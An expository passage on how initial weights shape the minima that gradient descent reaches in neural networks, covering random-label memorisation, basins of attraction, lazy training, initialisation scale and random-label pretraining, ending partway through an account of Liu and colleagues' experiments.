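# Initialisation and the minima that gradient descent reaches, including those that do not generalise

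## Minima, basins and the puzzle of generalisation

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples, and initialisation is the choice of their starting values. For an image classifier, each example is a picture with a label such as "cat" or "truck". A large network can match the same examples with many different settings of its weights, and some of these settings do much worse than others on new pictures. Researchers do not yet know how far the starting weights determine which setting training reaches.

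Training works by lowering a quantity called the training loss. If $\theta$ stands for the list of all the weights and $f(x;\theta)$ for the network's output on an input $x$, the loss over $n$ examples is

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,y_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ is large when the output disagrees with the label $y_i$. Gradient descent computes the direction in which the loss rises fastest, the gradient, and takes a small step the opposite way: $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\nabla L(\theta_t)$, with a step size $\eta$ called the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples, a minibatch, which is far cheaper than going through all of them. Test accuracy is the share of correct outputs on examples kept out of training, and a network generalises well when its test accuracy is high.

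An interpolating solution is a setting of the weights that fits every training example. Papers often call it a global minimum. The name is slightly loose because cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, approaches zero but never reaches it at finite weights. A poor minimum is an interpolating solution with low test accuracy. A network can have many such solutions when it is over-parameterised, meaning it has more weights than training examples. In the simplest case, an over-parameterised linear model, fitting the data means solving a system with fewer equations than unknowns, which has infinitely many solutions except in degenerate cases.

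### Fitting random labels

An experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave the subject its present form. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, they replaced every training label with one drawn at random and trained standard image classifiers on the result. Most of their tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. They trained with SGD and momentum (each step carries over part of the previous step's movement) and kept the learning-rate schedule they had used for the true labels. The table gives their results without data augmentation or weight decay.

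| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

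Random labels carry no information about the images, so a network can fit them only by memorising. The memorising networks scored 10% on test images, the same as guessing among ten classes. Training on random labels took longer than training on true ones, but only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images of pure noise. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in a thousand classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels without retuning.

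Zhang and colleagues supported the experiment with a proof that a two-layer network of ReLU units (each outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise) needs only $2n+d$ weights to fit any labelling of $n$ examples that each have $d$ input numbers. For the cropped CIFAR-10 images, where $n$ is 50,000 and $d$ is 2,352, that comes to 102,352 weights, and the small Inception network had sixteen times as many.

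The result is puzzling because the guarantees of statistical learning theory, the older theory of learning, hold only if the model class has limited capacity, that is, limited ability to fit arbitrary labels. Under such a guarantee, with high probability over the draw of the training set, training error and error on new data differ by at most $\epsilon$ for every function in the class at once. One standard measure of capacity, Rademacher complexity, closely resembles the random-label experiment. Computing it involves assigning random labels of plus or minus one to the inputs, finding the function in the class that agrees with them best, and averaging the agreement over many such draws. For networks that fit random labels perfectly, the measure is near its maximum of 1, and the resulting bound permits any test error.

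Networks trained with SGD can fit random labels, so SGD is not confined to a small and simple subset of the functions that the architecture can express. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that, if it were, training on random labels would leave a high training error. Yet the same architecture and algorithm generalise when trained on true labels. This does not contradict the theory, because its guarantees cover the worst case over all possible data, and an algorithm may do well without such a guarantee. But the theory no longer explains the success, and Sterkenburg and colleagues, writing in August 2026, still regard the explanation as missing.

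A network that has memorised random labels gets the true labels wrong, so it is not an example of a poor minimum for the true labels. To find such minima, Wu, Zhu and E (2017), in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, trained networks on correctly labelled examples together with an "attack set" of extra examples with deliberately wrong labels. The networks could fit both sets, so they fitted the real training set but failed on new data. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, used a similar method on photographs of house numbers. Ordinary training gave 97.1% test accuracy, and training with wrongly labelled examples added gave 28.2%, although both runs started from the same initial weights and reached 100% training accuracy. In a smaller two-class problem, they stopped ordinary training at regular intervals and searched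 for a poor minimum from each stopping point. They found one close by every time, so a lack of poor minima does not explain why ordinary training generalises.

### Two meanings of "basin"

Much of the literature describes the loss as a landscape over the space of weights, with minima at the bottom of basins. The word "basin" has two meanings. A low-loss basin is a connected region around a minimum where the training loss stays below a chosen threshold. A basin of attraction is the set of starting weights from which a given training procedure ends at a given minimum or region.

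A network with a single weight $w$ between 0 and 10 can illustrate the difference between a low-loss basin and a basin of attraction. Suppose the training loss has a peak at $w = 7$. To the left of the peak, the loss slopes gently from both sides towards a sharp minimum at 3, and it is below 0.1 only between 2.9 and 3.1. To the right, the loss falls steeply to a broad minimum, where it is below 0.1 from 7.5 to 9.5. With a threshold of 0.1, the low-loss basin of the sharp minimum is 0.2 wide and that of the broad minimum is 2 wide. But gradient descent with small steps moves downhill from wherever it starts, so every start between 0 and 7 ends at the sharp minimum. Its basin of attraction is therefore 7 wide, while that of the broad minimum is only 3 wide.

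Drawing values of $w$ at random until one has a loss below 0.1 gives a point on the floor ten times out of eleven, while gradient descent from a single random value ends in the notch seven times out of ten. If the notch is a poor minimum and the floor a good one, guessing nearly always succeeds and gradient descent usually fails. Real networks may look nothing like this. The example shows only that the size of the low-loss region around a minimum does not determine the size of the region from which gradient descent reaches it.

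Basins of attraction and low-loss basins also depend on different things. A large learning rate can carry gradient descent over the notch, which changes the basins of attraction but not the low-loss basins. Momentum also changes only the basins of attraction. Raising the threshold above the ridge merges the two low-loss basins into one but does not change where any training run ends.

Several of the main papers make claims about basins of attraction but measure the flatness of the loss around the minimum. Wu and colleagues define the basin of attraction exactly, for gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and infer its size from where random starts lead. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 from four different random distributions of starting weights, with six runs each. Mean test accuracy was between 79% and 85% for every distribution. They conclude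 that the basins of poor minima have almost zero volume compared with those of good ones. The runs do not support so strong a conclusion, because twenty-four runs without a failure would occur about three times in ten even if one start in twenty led to a poor minimum. A probability under the distribution of starting weights is also not a volume unless that distribution is uniform. For their direct measurements, Wu and colleagues used the curvature of the loss at the minimum, because they say the size of a basin is hard to estimate and a large basin often has a flat floor, although this is not true in the sketch above.

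Huang and colleagues likewise reason about the chance of landing in an "attraction basin", but they measure the region where the loss is below 0.1, a definition they say they chose because its volume is computable. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, use separate terms for the two regions. They use "basin" for the whole region that flows towards a low-loss area, and "neighbourhood" for the region they measure, which contains all the weights that can be reached from the trained network along a straight line on which the cost function stays below the threshold.

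Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) point out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* that the volume of a low-loss basin is often infinite. Multiplying one layer's weights by a factor $\alpha$ and dividing the next layer's by the same factor leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so a low-loss region can extend without limit. Scherlis and Belrose avoid the infinity by weighting each region by the probability that random initialisation would land in it.

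### Candidate explanations

If poor minima are plentiful but training rarely finds them, one possible explanation is implicit bias, the training algorithm's tendency to reach some interpolating solutions rather than others without any penalty in the loss. Zhang and colleagues gave the standard example, in which SGD trains a linear model from zero weights. If it fits the data, it ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes implicit bias as the prevailing explanation.

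The volume hypothesis holds that, among weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill far more of weight space than those that do not. On this view, the algorithm matters less for generalisation than the architecture, because almost any procedure that finds fitting weights will tend to find ones that generalise well. Pakman and colleagues trace this form of the hypothesis to Chiang and colleagues in 2022, and suggest that later tests disagreed because they used training sets of very different sizes.

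The third candidate is explicit regularisation, which means deliberately adding something to training that favours some solutions over others. Weight decay, for example, penalises large weights. Data augmentation also counts, because adding cropped, flipped or otherwise altered copies of the training images favours networks whose outputs stay the same under such changes. Zhang and colleagues judged explicit regularisation "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for good generalisation. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) gave it a much larger role in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, after experiments in which networks fitted random labels first and true labels afterwards.

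The results of Zhang and colleagues are less one-sided than their judgement suggests. Removing weight decay and random cropping lowered the small Inception network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.05% to 85.75%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell 18 points when all explicit regularisation was removed, from 77.84% to 59.80%, which is still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. Their table also provides evidence that the training algorithm alone cannot explain generalisation. Under the same training method, the fully connected networks fitted the true labels as well as the convolutional ones but scored more than 20 points lower on new images. Architecture clearly matters, as the volume hypothesis would predict, but an algorithm whose implicit bias depends on the architecture would produce the same pattern.

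Knowing an algorithm's implicit bias towards small or smooth solutions does not explain why those solutions predict well, and experiments on SGD alone cannot explain it either. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem does so. Zhang and colleagues had earlier found that a smaller solution does not always predict better. When they preprocessed a set of handwritten digits before fitting a linear model, the size of the smallest solution rose from about 220 to 390, but the test error halved.

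### What it means for initialisation to determine the minimum

The claim that initialisation determines the minimum can mean that it determines the final value of every weight. This is trivially true when training is deterministic. Gradient descent on the full training set, with a fixed learning-rate schedule, always takes the same initial weights to the same final weights, apart from rounding errors. SGD also depends on the order of the minibatches, and is deterministic once that order is fixed.

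The claim can also be about the function that the network learns, meaning its output on every possible input. Two runs may finish far apart in weight space and still have learned the same function, because swapping two hidden units together with their connections leaves every output the same, and so does the rescaling of layers that Fan and colleagues describe.

A claim that initialisation matters can also be about how well the learned function generalises. Initialisation may greatly change which function is learned without changing its accuracy. For example, two classifiers with 85% accuracy on 10,000 test images make 1,500 mistakes each, and if they never err on the same image, they disagree on 3,000 images.

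The dispute is about the function the trained network computes and how accurate it is. On accuracy, Liu and colleagues observe that networks trained by SGD from independent random starts tend to generalise about equally well, so the choice among ordinary random starts seems to matter little. They also note that if poor minima exist, so do starts that lead to them, because training can begin at a poor minimum itself, where the gradient is practically zero and the weights stay where they are. Preparing such a start without first searching for a poor minimum of the true loss is not trivial, but Liu and colleagues did so using only the training images, without their correct labels.

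## How the starting weights carry over into the solution

In linear regression with more weights than examples, a formula gives the exact solution that gradient descent reaches from any given starting weights. The model multiplies each of its $d$ input numbers by a weight and adds up the results, so its output on an input $x$ is $x\cdot w$, where $w$ is the list of weights. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the $n$ training inputs, and let $y$ be the list of their targets. The weights fit the data when $Xw=y$.

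### What training leaves unchanged

For the squared loss $L(w)=\tfrac12\lVert Xw-y\rVert^2$, the gradient is $X^\top(Xw-y)$. This is a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by the model's current error on it. Every step therefore moves the weights along some combination of the training inputs, and no step moves them in a direction perpendicular to all the inputs. If training ends at an interpolating solution $w_\infty$, the total movement is also a combination of the inputs, so $w_\infty=w_0+X^\top c$ for some list of coefficients $c$. Substituting this into $Xw_\infty=y$ gives $c=(XX^\top)^{-1}(y-Xw_0)$, and hence

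$$w_\infty=w_0+X^+(y-Xw_0),\qquad X^+=X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}.$$

The inverse exists as long as no training input is a combination of the others. The same formula can be written as

$$w_\infty=X^+y+(I-X^+X)\,w_0 .$$

The term $X^+y$ is the same for every start. It is the interpolating solution with the smallest Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), and gradient descent reaches it when the weights start at zero. The other term is the part of the starting weights that is perpendicular to every training input, and training leaves it unchanged. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) describes this as a form of implicit regularisation because gradient descent does not enlarge that part, although it does not shrink it either.

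Suppose a model is trained on a single example, the input $(1,1)$ with target 2, and the true weights are $(1,1)$. If the weights start at $(0,0)$, the model outputs 0, which is 2 too low, and gradient descent adds $(1,1)$ to the weights and ends at $(1,1)$. If the weights start at $(5,-5)$, the model also outputs 0, so gradient descent again adds $(1,1)$ and ends at $(6,-4)$. Both solutions fit the example exactly, and both runs have the same training loss at every step and move the weights the same distance, about 1.41. But on the new input $(1,0)$, where the correct output is 1, the first model predicts 1 and the second predicts 6.

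Each run ends at the interpolating solution nearest to its start. *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (2018) lists this among the key properties of gradient descent in over-parameterised linear regression. A short distance between start and solution therefore doesn't indicate that the solution is good. The example also overstates the benefit of starting at zero. If the true weights were $(2,0)$, they would fit the training example equally well, but a run from $(0,0)$ would still end at $(1,1)$ and predict 1 on the new input instead of 2. A run from $(1,-1)$ would end at the true weights.

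In this example, the weights that fit the data form a straight line, $w_1+w_2=2$, and the loss is below a given threshold in an infinitely long strip around that line. Good and poor solutions therefore share one low-loss basin. Each solution has its own basin of attraction, which is the line of starting weights that passes through it perpendicular to the strip. *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) makes the general point that gradient descent can reach every interpolating linear model if the starting weights are varied.

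Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, worked out the average cost of the leftover part. They assumed random inputs and true weights drawn at random with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_w$, and drew the starting weights in the same way with standard deviation $\sigma_0$. They call the directions that training never changes a "frozen subspace". When the targets contain no noise, their formula gives a test error after unlimited training of

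$$\Big(1-\frac{n}{d}\Big)\big(\sigma_w^2+\sigma_0^2\big).$$

The first factor is the share of frozen directions. With half as many examples as weights, a start at zero gives an error of $\sigma_w^2/2$. If the starting weights are as large as the true ones, the error doubles to $\sigma_w^2$, the same as for a model that always outputs zero. If they are ten times as large, the error is about fifty times $\sigma_w^2$. Zero is the best start on average here because the true weights have mean zero, so a random leftover adds error more often than it removes it.

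Despite their noise, minibatch steps stay within the span of the training inputs, as full-batch steps do, because each minibatch gradient is a combination of the inputs in that batch. *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent* (2018) proves that SGD on one example at a time ends at the interpolating solution nearest to the start, just as full gradient descent does, if the step size is no larger than $1/\lVert x_i\rVert^2$ for every training input $x_i$. Momentum also stays within this span because it repeats parts of earlier steps.

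Weight decay does remove the leftover. It shrinks all the weights a little at every step:

$$w_{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t-\eta\nabla L(w_t),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. In the frozen directions the gradient is zero, so only the shrinking acts there, and after $t$ steps it has multiplied the leftover by $(1-\eta\lambda)^t$. This tends to zero from any start. *Minnorm training* (2018) tests a related algorithm, which also shrinks weights in the frozen directions, on deep linear networks (several layers that together still compute a linear function). The algorithm reached the same test error whatever the spread of the initial weights, while the error of ordinary gradient descent depended on that spread. Its final error matched that of a linear model without any weights in the frozen directions. Whether weight decay does the same in deep nonlinear networks is a matter for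 experiment.

### Networks that behave like linear models

A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, but close to the start $\theta_0$ it is approximately linear:

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

If this approximation stays accurate until training ends, the network behaves like linear regression with the input $x$ replaced by a fixed list of features, the gradient $\nabla f(x;\theta_0)$. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) call this lazy training in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. It is also called the kernel regime, because a model with fixed features is equivalent to a kernel method, which makes predictions from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs.

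Training becomes lazy when the network's output is very sensitive to its weights. Suppose the output must rise by 1, and moving the weights a distance of 1 achieves that. If one multiplies the network's output by 100, a move of 0.01 is enough, and over so short a distance the gradients hardly change. For the squared loss, Chizat and colleagues express this as a condition on the start:

$$\kappa=\lVert f(\theta_0)-y\rVert\,\frac{\lVert D^2f(\theta_0)\rVert}{\lVert Df(\theta_0)\rVert^2}\ll 1 .$$

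Here $f(\theta_0)$ is the list of initial outputs, $Df$ measures how fast the outputs change with the weights, and $D^2f$ measures how fast that rate changes. Multiplying the output by $\alpha$ multiplies the numerator by $\alpha$ and the denominator by $\alpha^2$, so $\kappa$ falls as $1/\alpha$, provided the initial outputs stay bounded.

Larger starting weights have the same effect. In a ReLU network with $q$ layers and no bias terms (constants added to each unit), multiplying all the weights by 10 multiplies the output by $10^q$. To keep the initial output from growing too, Chizat and colleagues paired each hidden unit with a copy that has the same incoming weights and the opposite outgoing weight, so that the two cancel and the initial output is exactly zero.

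Without such a correction, part of the initial output survives training, just as part of $w_0$ does in linear regression. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*, derived a formula for what remains. Let $f_0$ be the function that the network computes at the start and $\hat f_0$ the function that it would learn from zero output if its targets were the values of $f_0$ at the training inputs. The function after training is then

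$$f_\infty=f_\infty^{\text{zero}}+f_0-\hat f_0,$$

where $f_\infty^{\text{zero}}$ is the result of training on the real targets from zero output. Training removes only the part of $f_0$ that the network could have inferred from the training inputs. In the two-weight example, $f_0$ for the start $(5,-5)$ is $5x_1-5x_2$, which is zero at the training input, so all of it remains. Averaged over random starts whose output has mean zero, the remainder can only add to the squared test error.

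The proof applies to regression in the lazy regime. It does not cover cross-entropy, because the minimum of that loss lies at infinite weights and the linear approximation breaks down as the weights grow. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that the formula also holds approximately in regression networks outside the lazy regime. When they cancelled the initial output of such a network with a mirrored copy, it trained faster and generalised better.

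Lazy networks often generalise worse, even when their initial output is zero. Chizat and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network with 50 hidden units to imitate one with three, using 1,000 examples, each with 100 input values. Test loss rose with the size of the starting weights until it levelled off at the loss of the linear approximation. With small starting weights, the hidden units turned towards the three directions that determine the target network's output, which lazy units cannot do because they barely move.

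Chizat and colleagues trained a widened VGG-11, a convolutional network, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. It reached 89.7% test accuracy with standard training and only 61.7% in the lazy regime. But the lazy network also reached only 61.0% on the training images, so it had not found an interpolating solution, and the result does not show that lazy training reaches poor minima. They attribute this low training accuracy to features so nearly redundant that gradient descent learns very slowly in some directions.

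### Small and large starting weights

The interpolating solution that gradient descent reaches changes as the scale of the starting weights goes from very small to very large. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) derives this dependence exactly for a simple model. The model's output is still $x\cdot w$, but each weight is a difference of two squares, $w_i=u_i^2-v_i^2$, and training adjusts $u$ and $v$. Every entry of $u$ and $v$ starts at the same value $\alpha$, so every $w_i$ starts at zero whatever the scale. The solution therefore has no leftover from the starting $w$, unlike in linear regression.

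The gradient for $u_i$ contains the factor $u_i$ itself, because the slope of $u_i^2$ is $2u_i$. With infinitely small steps, $u_i$ therefore grows or shrinks exponentially, and $v_i$ does the opposite. At the end of training,

$$w_i=2\alpha^2\sinh(c_i),$$

where the list $c$ is a combination of the training inputs and $\sinh(c)=(e^c-e^{-c})/2$. In linear regression from zero, the weights themselves are such a combination. Here the combination first passes through an exponential, which exaggerates the differences between weights. When $\alpha$ is large, a small $c$ is enough to fit the data, and $\sinh(c)\approx c$, so the result is nearly the same as in linear regression. When $\alpha$ is small, $c$ has to be large, and a weight with a slightly larger $c_i$ ends up far ahead of the others.

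Woodworth and colleagues proved that the solution is the one that minimises the following penalty among all those that fit the data:

$$Q_\alpha(w)=\alpha^2\sum_i q\!\left(\frac{w_i}{\alpha^2}\right),\qquad q(z)=2-\sqrt{4+z^2}+z\,\operatorname{arcsinh}\!\left(\frac z2\right).$$

This penalty describes the implicit bias of gradient descent from a start of size $\alpha$. For small $z$, $q(z)$ is close to $z^2/4$, so a large $\alpha$ makes the penalty proportional to the sum of squared weights. For large $z$, $q(z)$ grows like $|z|\log|z|$, and as $\alpha$ tends to zero, the penalty favours the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. That solution tends to be sparse, with many weights at zero.

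The example with input $(2,1)$ and target 2 shows the transition. All weights with $2w_1+w_2=2$ fit this example. Solving the equations above for several values of $\alpha$ gives the following solutions.

| Starting value $\alpha$ | Solution $(w_1,w_2)$ |
|---|---|
| Limit of large $\alpha$ (smallest Euclidean norm) | (0.8, 0.4) |
| 1 | (0.803, 0.394) |
| 0.1 | (0.952, 0.097) |
| 0.01 | (0.995, 0.010) |
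| Limit of small $\alpha$ (smallest sum of absolute values) | (1, 0) |

On the new input $(0,1)$, the solutions at the two extremes predict 0.4 and 0. Which prediction is right depends on the true weights. Small starting weights are better when the true weights are sparse, but not in general. If only $r$ of the $d$ true weights are nonzero, the sparse solution predicts well from a number of examples proportional to $r\log d$. The solution with the smallest Euclidean norm needs a number proportional to $d$, even though it also fits smaller training sets perfectly.

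Gradient descent may need extremely small starting weights to get near the sparse limit. If the input is $(1.1,1)$ instead of $(2,1)$, the two weights have almost equal inputs, and the second weight falls to a hundredth of the first only when $\alpha$ is about $10^{-11}$. Woodworth and colleagues proved that some problems require an exponentially small $\alpha$. Training from very small weights is also slow, because the gradient is zero when all the $u_i$ and $v_i$ are zero. Deeper versions of the model, with third or higher powers in place of squares, reach the sparse limit at much larger values of $\alpha$.

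In the model of Woodworth and colleagues, the relative sizes of the starting values matter when the scale $\alpha$ is large but not in the limit of small $\alpha$. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) qualifies this for a two-layer version, in which each weight is the product of an incoming and an outgoing value. If the two values start very unequal, the model can stay in the kernel regime even when $\alpha$ is small. Test error was lowest when the two layers started in balance.

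Woodworth and colleagues also trained ordinary two-layer ReLU networks with 5,000 hidden units on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, multiplying a standard random start by different values of $\alpha$. Every network reached 100% training accuracy. Test error was about 1.4% for $\alpha$ up to 2 and about 2.4% for $\alpha$ of 50 or more. The higher error is close to the 2.7% they got by training only the output layer on top of random hidden units, which suggests that the large start prevented useful changes in the hidden layer. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 showed a similar pattern, again with perfect training accuracy throughout.

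In these experiments the standard start, $\alpha=1$, was just small enough to avoid the kernel regime. Standard recipes fix the scale of the weights and randomise only their individual values, so comparing ordinary random starts does not reveal the effect of scale. Even with a large start, the MNIST network classified more than 97% of new digits correctly, so the minimum it reached was not very poor.

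### Random starts that lead to memorisation

Mehta, Cutkosky and Neyshabur (2020), in *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization*, found random starts from which SGD reaches very poor minima. They trained a two-layer network with 1,024 hidden units on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Each hidden unit applied a sine function to a weighted sum of the pixels. They drew the first-layer weights from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and varied only $\sigma$. They initialised the output layer with a standard recipe and trained the network using plain SGD with a learning rate of 0.01.

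The networks fitted every training example at each scale. As $\sigma$ grew, their test accuracy fell from well above chance towards chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 1% on CIFAR-100. The networks trained only on correct labels and started from random weights that contained no information about the images, yet at large $\sigma$ they reached minima that generalise poorly.

The explanation that Mehta and colleagues propose concerns the hidden layer's output, $\phi(W_1x)$, where $W_1$ holds the first-layer weights and $\phi$ is the sine. They bound how similar these outputs are for two images $x$ and $x'$ at the start:

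$$\big|\,\mathbb E\,\langle\phi(W_1x),\phi(W_1x')\rangle\,\big|\le h\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\sigma^2\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2}\right),$$

where $h$ is the number of hidden units. Suppose the two images are a distance of 10 apart. For $\sigma=0.01$, the exponential is 0.995, so the bound permits almost any similarity. For $\sigma=0.1$ it is 0.61, and for $\sigma=1$ it is about $2\times10^{-22}$. At the largest of these scales, the hidden layer's outputs for any two different images are nearly perpendicular on average, even if both images show the same kind of object.

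Mehta and colleagues state the bound for any two inputs, but it fails for opposite inputs, $x'=-x$. Because $\sin(-z)=-\sin(z)$, these inputs have exactly opposite hidden outputs however large $\sigma$ is, and the product of these outputs is large and negative. Computing the expectation directly shows that the bound holds whenever $x\cdot x'\ge 0$, which is always true for raw pixel values because they are never negative.

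If the hidden outputs for two images are perpendicular, training on one image has almost no effect on the output for the other. The gradient for the output layer is proportional to $\phi(W_1x)$, so a step that corrects the output for $x$ changes the output for $x'$ in proportion to $\langle\phi(W_1x),\phi(W_1x')\rangle$. The network can then fit its training images one by one, like entries in a table. The hidden output for a test image is nearly perpendicular to those for all the training images, so training leaves the test image's output close to its random starting value. The same thing happens in the two-weight example, where training on $(1,1)$ could not correct the weights in the perpendicular direction.

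The match with the real network is only approximate. With 1,024 hidden units, random fluctuations leave a similarity of about 3% between two typical images, and 50,000 vectors in a space of 1,024 dimensions cannot all be perpendicular. When Mehta and colleagues froze the first layer and trained only the output layer, the network no longer reached perfect training accuracy, though test accuracy still collapsed at large scales. So the first layer must also change a little for the network to memorise every image. This change is small relative to the weights, as in lazy training, and the ratio of gradient size to weight size fell as $\sigma$ rose.

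To test the explanation, they measured how well the gradients of different examples agree. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on example $i$, their measure of gradient alignment is

$$\Omega=\frac{\mathbb E_{i\neq j}\,\langle g_i,g_j\rangle}{\big(\mathbb E\,\lVert g_i\rVert\big)^2}.$$

Gradient alignment equals 1 if all the gradients are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two gradients of equal length at an angle of 60 degrees give 0.5. Mehta and colleagues computed alignment separately within each class, because training on one image of a truck should help with other trucks, and then averaged over the classes. On all three datasets, alignment fell with test accuracy as $\sigma$ increased. A related measure, which compares the hidden outputs instead of the gradients, fell when they shuffled the labels and rose when they switched to convolutional networks that generalise better.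 These are correlations, and alignment could be partly a by-product of whatever makes a network generalise. The direct argument for the sine network is stronger, because its loss of similarity follows from the starting weights alone.

Mehta and colleagues varied the first layer's learning rate over a wide range at $\sigma=1$ to check whether a poor choice of rate had caused the failure, since the first layer barely changes when its weights are large and its gradients are small. Test accuracy stayed near chance at every rate that let the network fit the training set, and at the highest rates the network could no longer fit it. A four-layer network memorised the training set in the same way.

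ReLU networks also lose accuracy as the scale increases, but the drop is much smaller and levels off. Multiplying the first-layer weights by 10 multiplies every hidden output of a ReLU layer by 10 and leaves the angles between different images' output vectors unchanged, so images that were similar at the start remain similar. Mehta and colleagues attribute the remaining drop to the loss function. With cross-entropy, the gradient at the network's outputs is $p-y$, where $p$ is the list of probabilities the network assigns to the classes and $y$ has a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere.

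When the scale is very small, a ten-class network assigns 0.1 to every class. The gradient is then $-0.9$ for the correct class and $0.1$ for each of the others, and is the same for all images of a class. When the scale is very large, the network initially assigns nearly all the probability to one essentially random class. If that class is correct, the gradient is zero. Otherwise it is $-1$ for the correct class and $1$ for the chosen one, and two images of the same class with different wrong guesses have gradients 60 degrees apart. These gradients are less aligned than at small scale but far from perpendicular, which helps to explain why ReLU networks do not fall to chance accuracy. On this account, dividing the outputs by a number that grows with the scale before converting them to probabilities should remove the effect.

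The accuracy of a solution depends on the scale of the starting weights together with the activation function and the loss. Smaller starting weights are not always better, even for the sine network. Below a certain scale, shrinking them further continued to increase alignment but did not raise test accuracy.

### Delayed generalisation

Large starting weights can also determine when a network generalises. In grokking, a network fits its training data early, predicts badly on new data for a long time, and then improves sharply as training continues. The linear example shows the same delay with weight decay, because the decay removes the leftover part of the starting weights much more slowly than gradient descent fits the data.

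This example again uses the training input $(1,1)$ with target 2 and the starting weights $(5,-5)$, with a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of strength 0.01.

| Steps | Output on the training input (target 2) | Output on the new input $(1,0)$ (correct output 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 5.00 |
| 20 | 1.97 | 5.88 |
| 1,000 | 1.99 | 2.83 |
| 5,000 | 1.99 | 1.03 |

The error on the training input shrinks by about a fifth at each step, so the model fits its data almost perfectly after 20 steps. The leftover shrinks by only a thousandth at each step, so the prediction on the new input takes thousands of steps to become accurate. Weight decay also keeps the output on the training input slightly below its target. When the weights start at $(0.05,-0.05)$, the prediction on the new input is already 1.03 after 20 steps, so there is no delay. Without weight decay, the large start leaves the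 prediction at 6 however long training continues.

The delay in this model is proportional to the logarithm of the size of the starting weights, divided by the strength of the weight decay. Making the starting weights 100 times as large adds about 4,600 steps here. The calculation shows that large starting weights and weak weight decay are enough to delay generalisation, but it does not show that every case of grokking arises this way. A network can also leave the lazy regime late in training and learn new features, which a linear model with fixed inputs cannot do.

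For the same reason, the low test accuracies that Mehta and colleagues report might improve under other training methods. They used no weight decay and in most experiments stopped once the network had fitted every training example. In the linear model, weight decay would have had almost no effect by then.

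## Training first on random labels

Mehta and colleagues reached poor minima by making the random starting weights very large. Liu and colleagues reached them by first training networks on random labels, and they call the resulting weights an adversarial initialisation. They then trained the networks on the correct labels with plain SGD, without momentum, weight decay or data augmentation. The networks fitted the training images but did much worse on new ones than networks trained from an ordinary random start.

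### Preparing the start

Liu and colleagues begin with ordinary random weights and make $R$ copies of every training image. They set a random $N$% of the pixels in each copy to zero and give each copy its own label, drawn at random from all the classes. They then train the network on this enlarged set with plain SGD until it fits every copy, or until training converges if the architecture cannot fit them all. The final weights are the random-label start.

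A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so with $N=10$ each copy loses about 102 of them. With $R=5$, the 50,000 training images become 250,000 copies. Two copies of the same picture look nearly identical but have different labels about 90% of the time. The network can then fit both only if its output depends on which pixels are missing. Data augmentation instead gives all altered copies of an image the same label.

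Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect with a problem in two dimensions. They drew 50 points from each of two well-separated Gaussian clouds and trained a small ReLU network, with 100 hidden units per layer, to tell the clouds apart. When training started from a random initialisation, the network's decision boundary (the line where its predicted class changes) was nearly as far as possible from the points on either side. After training on random labels, the boundary was extremely complicated and passed very close to some points. When they then trained this network on the correct labels, it classified all 100 points correctly, but the boundary remained needlessly complicated and close to some of them.

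Plain SGD changes the boundary only as far as the training points require. Once a point is safely on the correct side, it contributes almost no gradient, and large parts of the plane have no training points to correct the output. Part of the starting function therefore remains, much as part of the starting weights does in linear regression, although no formula gives that part for this network.

### Accuracy from the two starts

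In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues trained the convolutional networks VGG16, ResNet18, ResNet50 and DenseNet40 on each of four datasets. These were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CINIC-10 (a larger collection of small photographs, with 90,000 for training and 90,000 for testing) and a restricted version of ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. They ran each setting with five random seeds. For CIFAR, the learning rate was 0.1 for the first 150 epochs (passes through the training set), 0.01 for the next 100 and 0.001 for the last 100.

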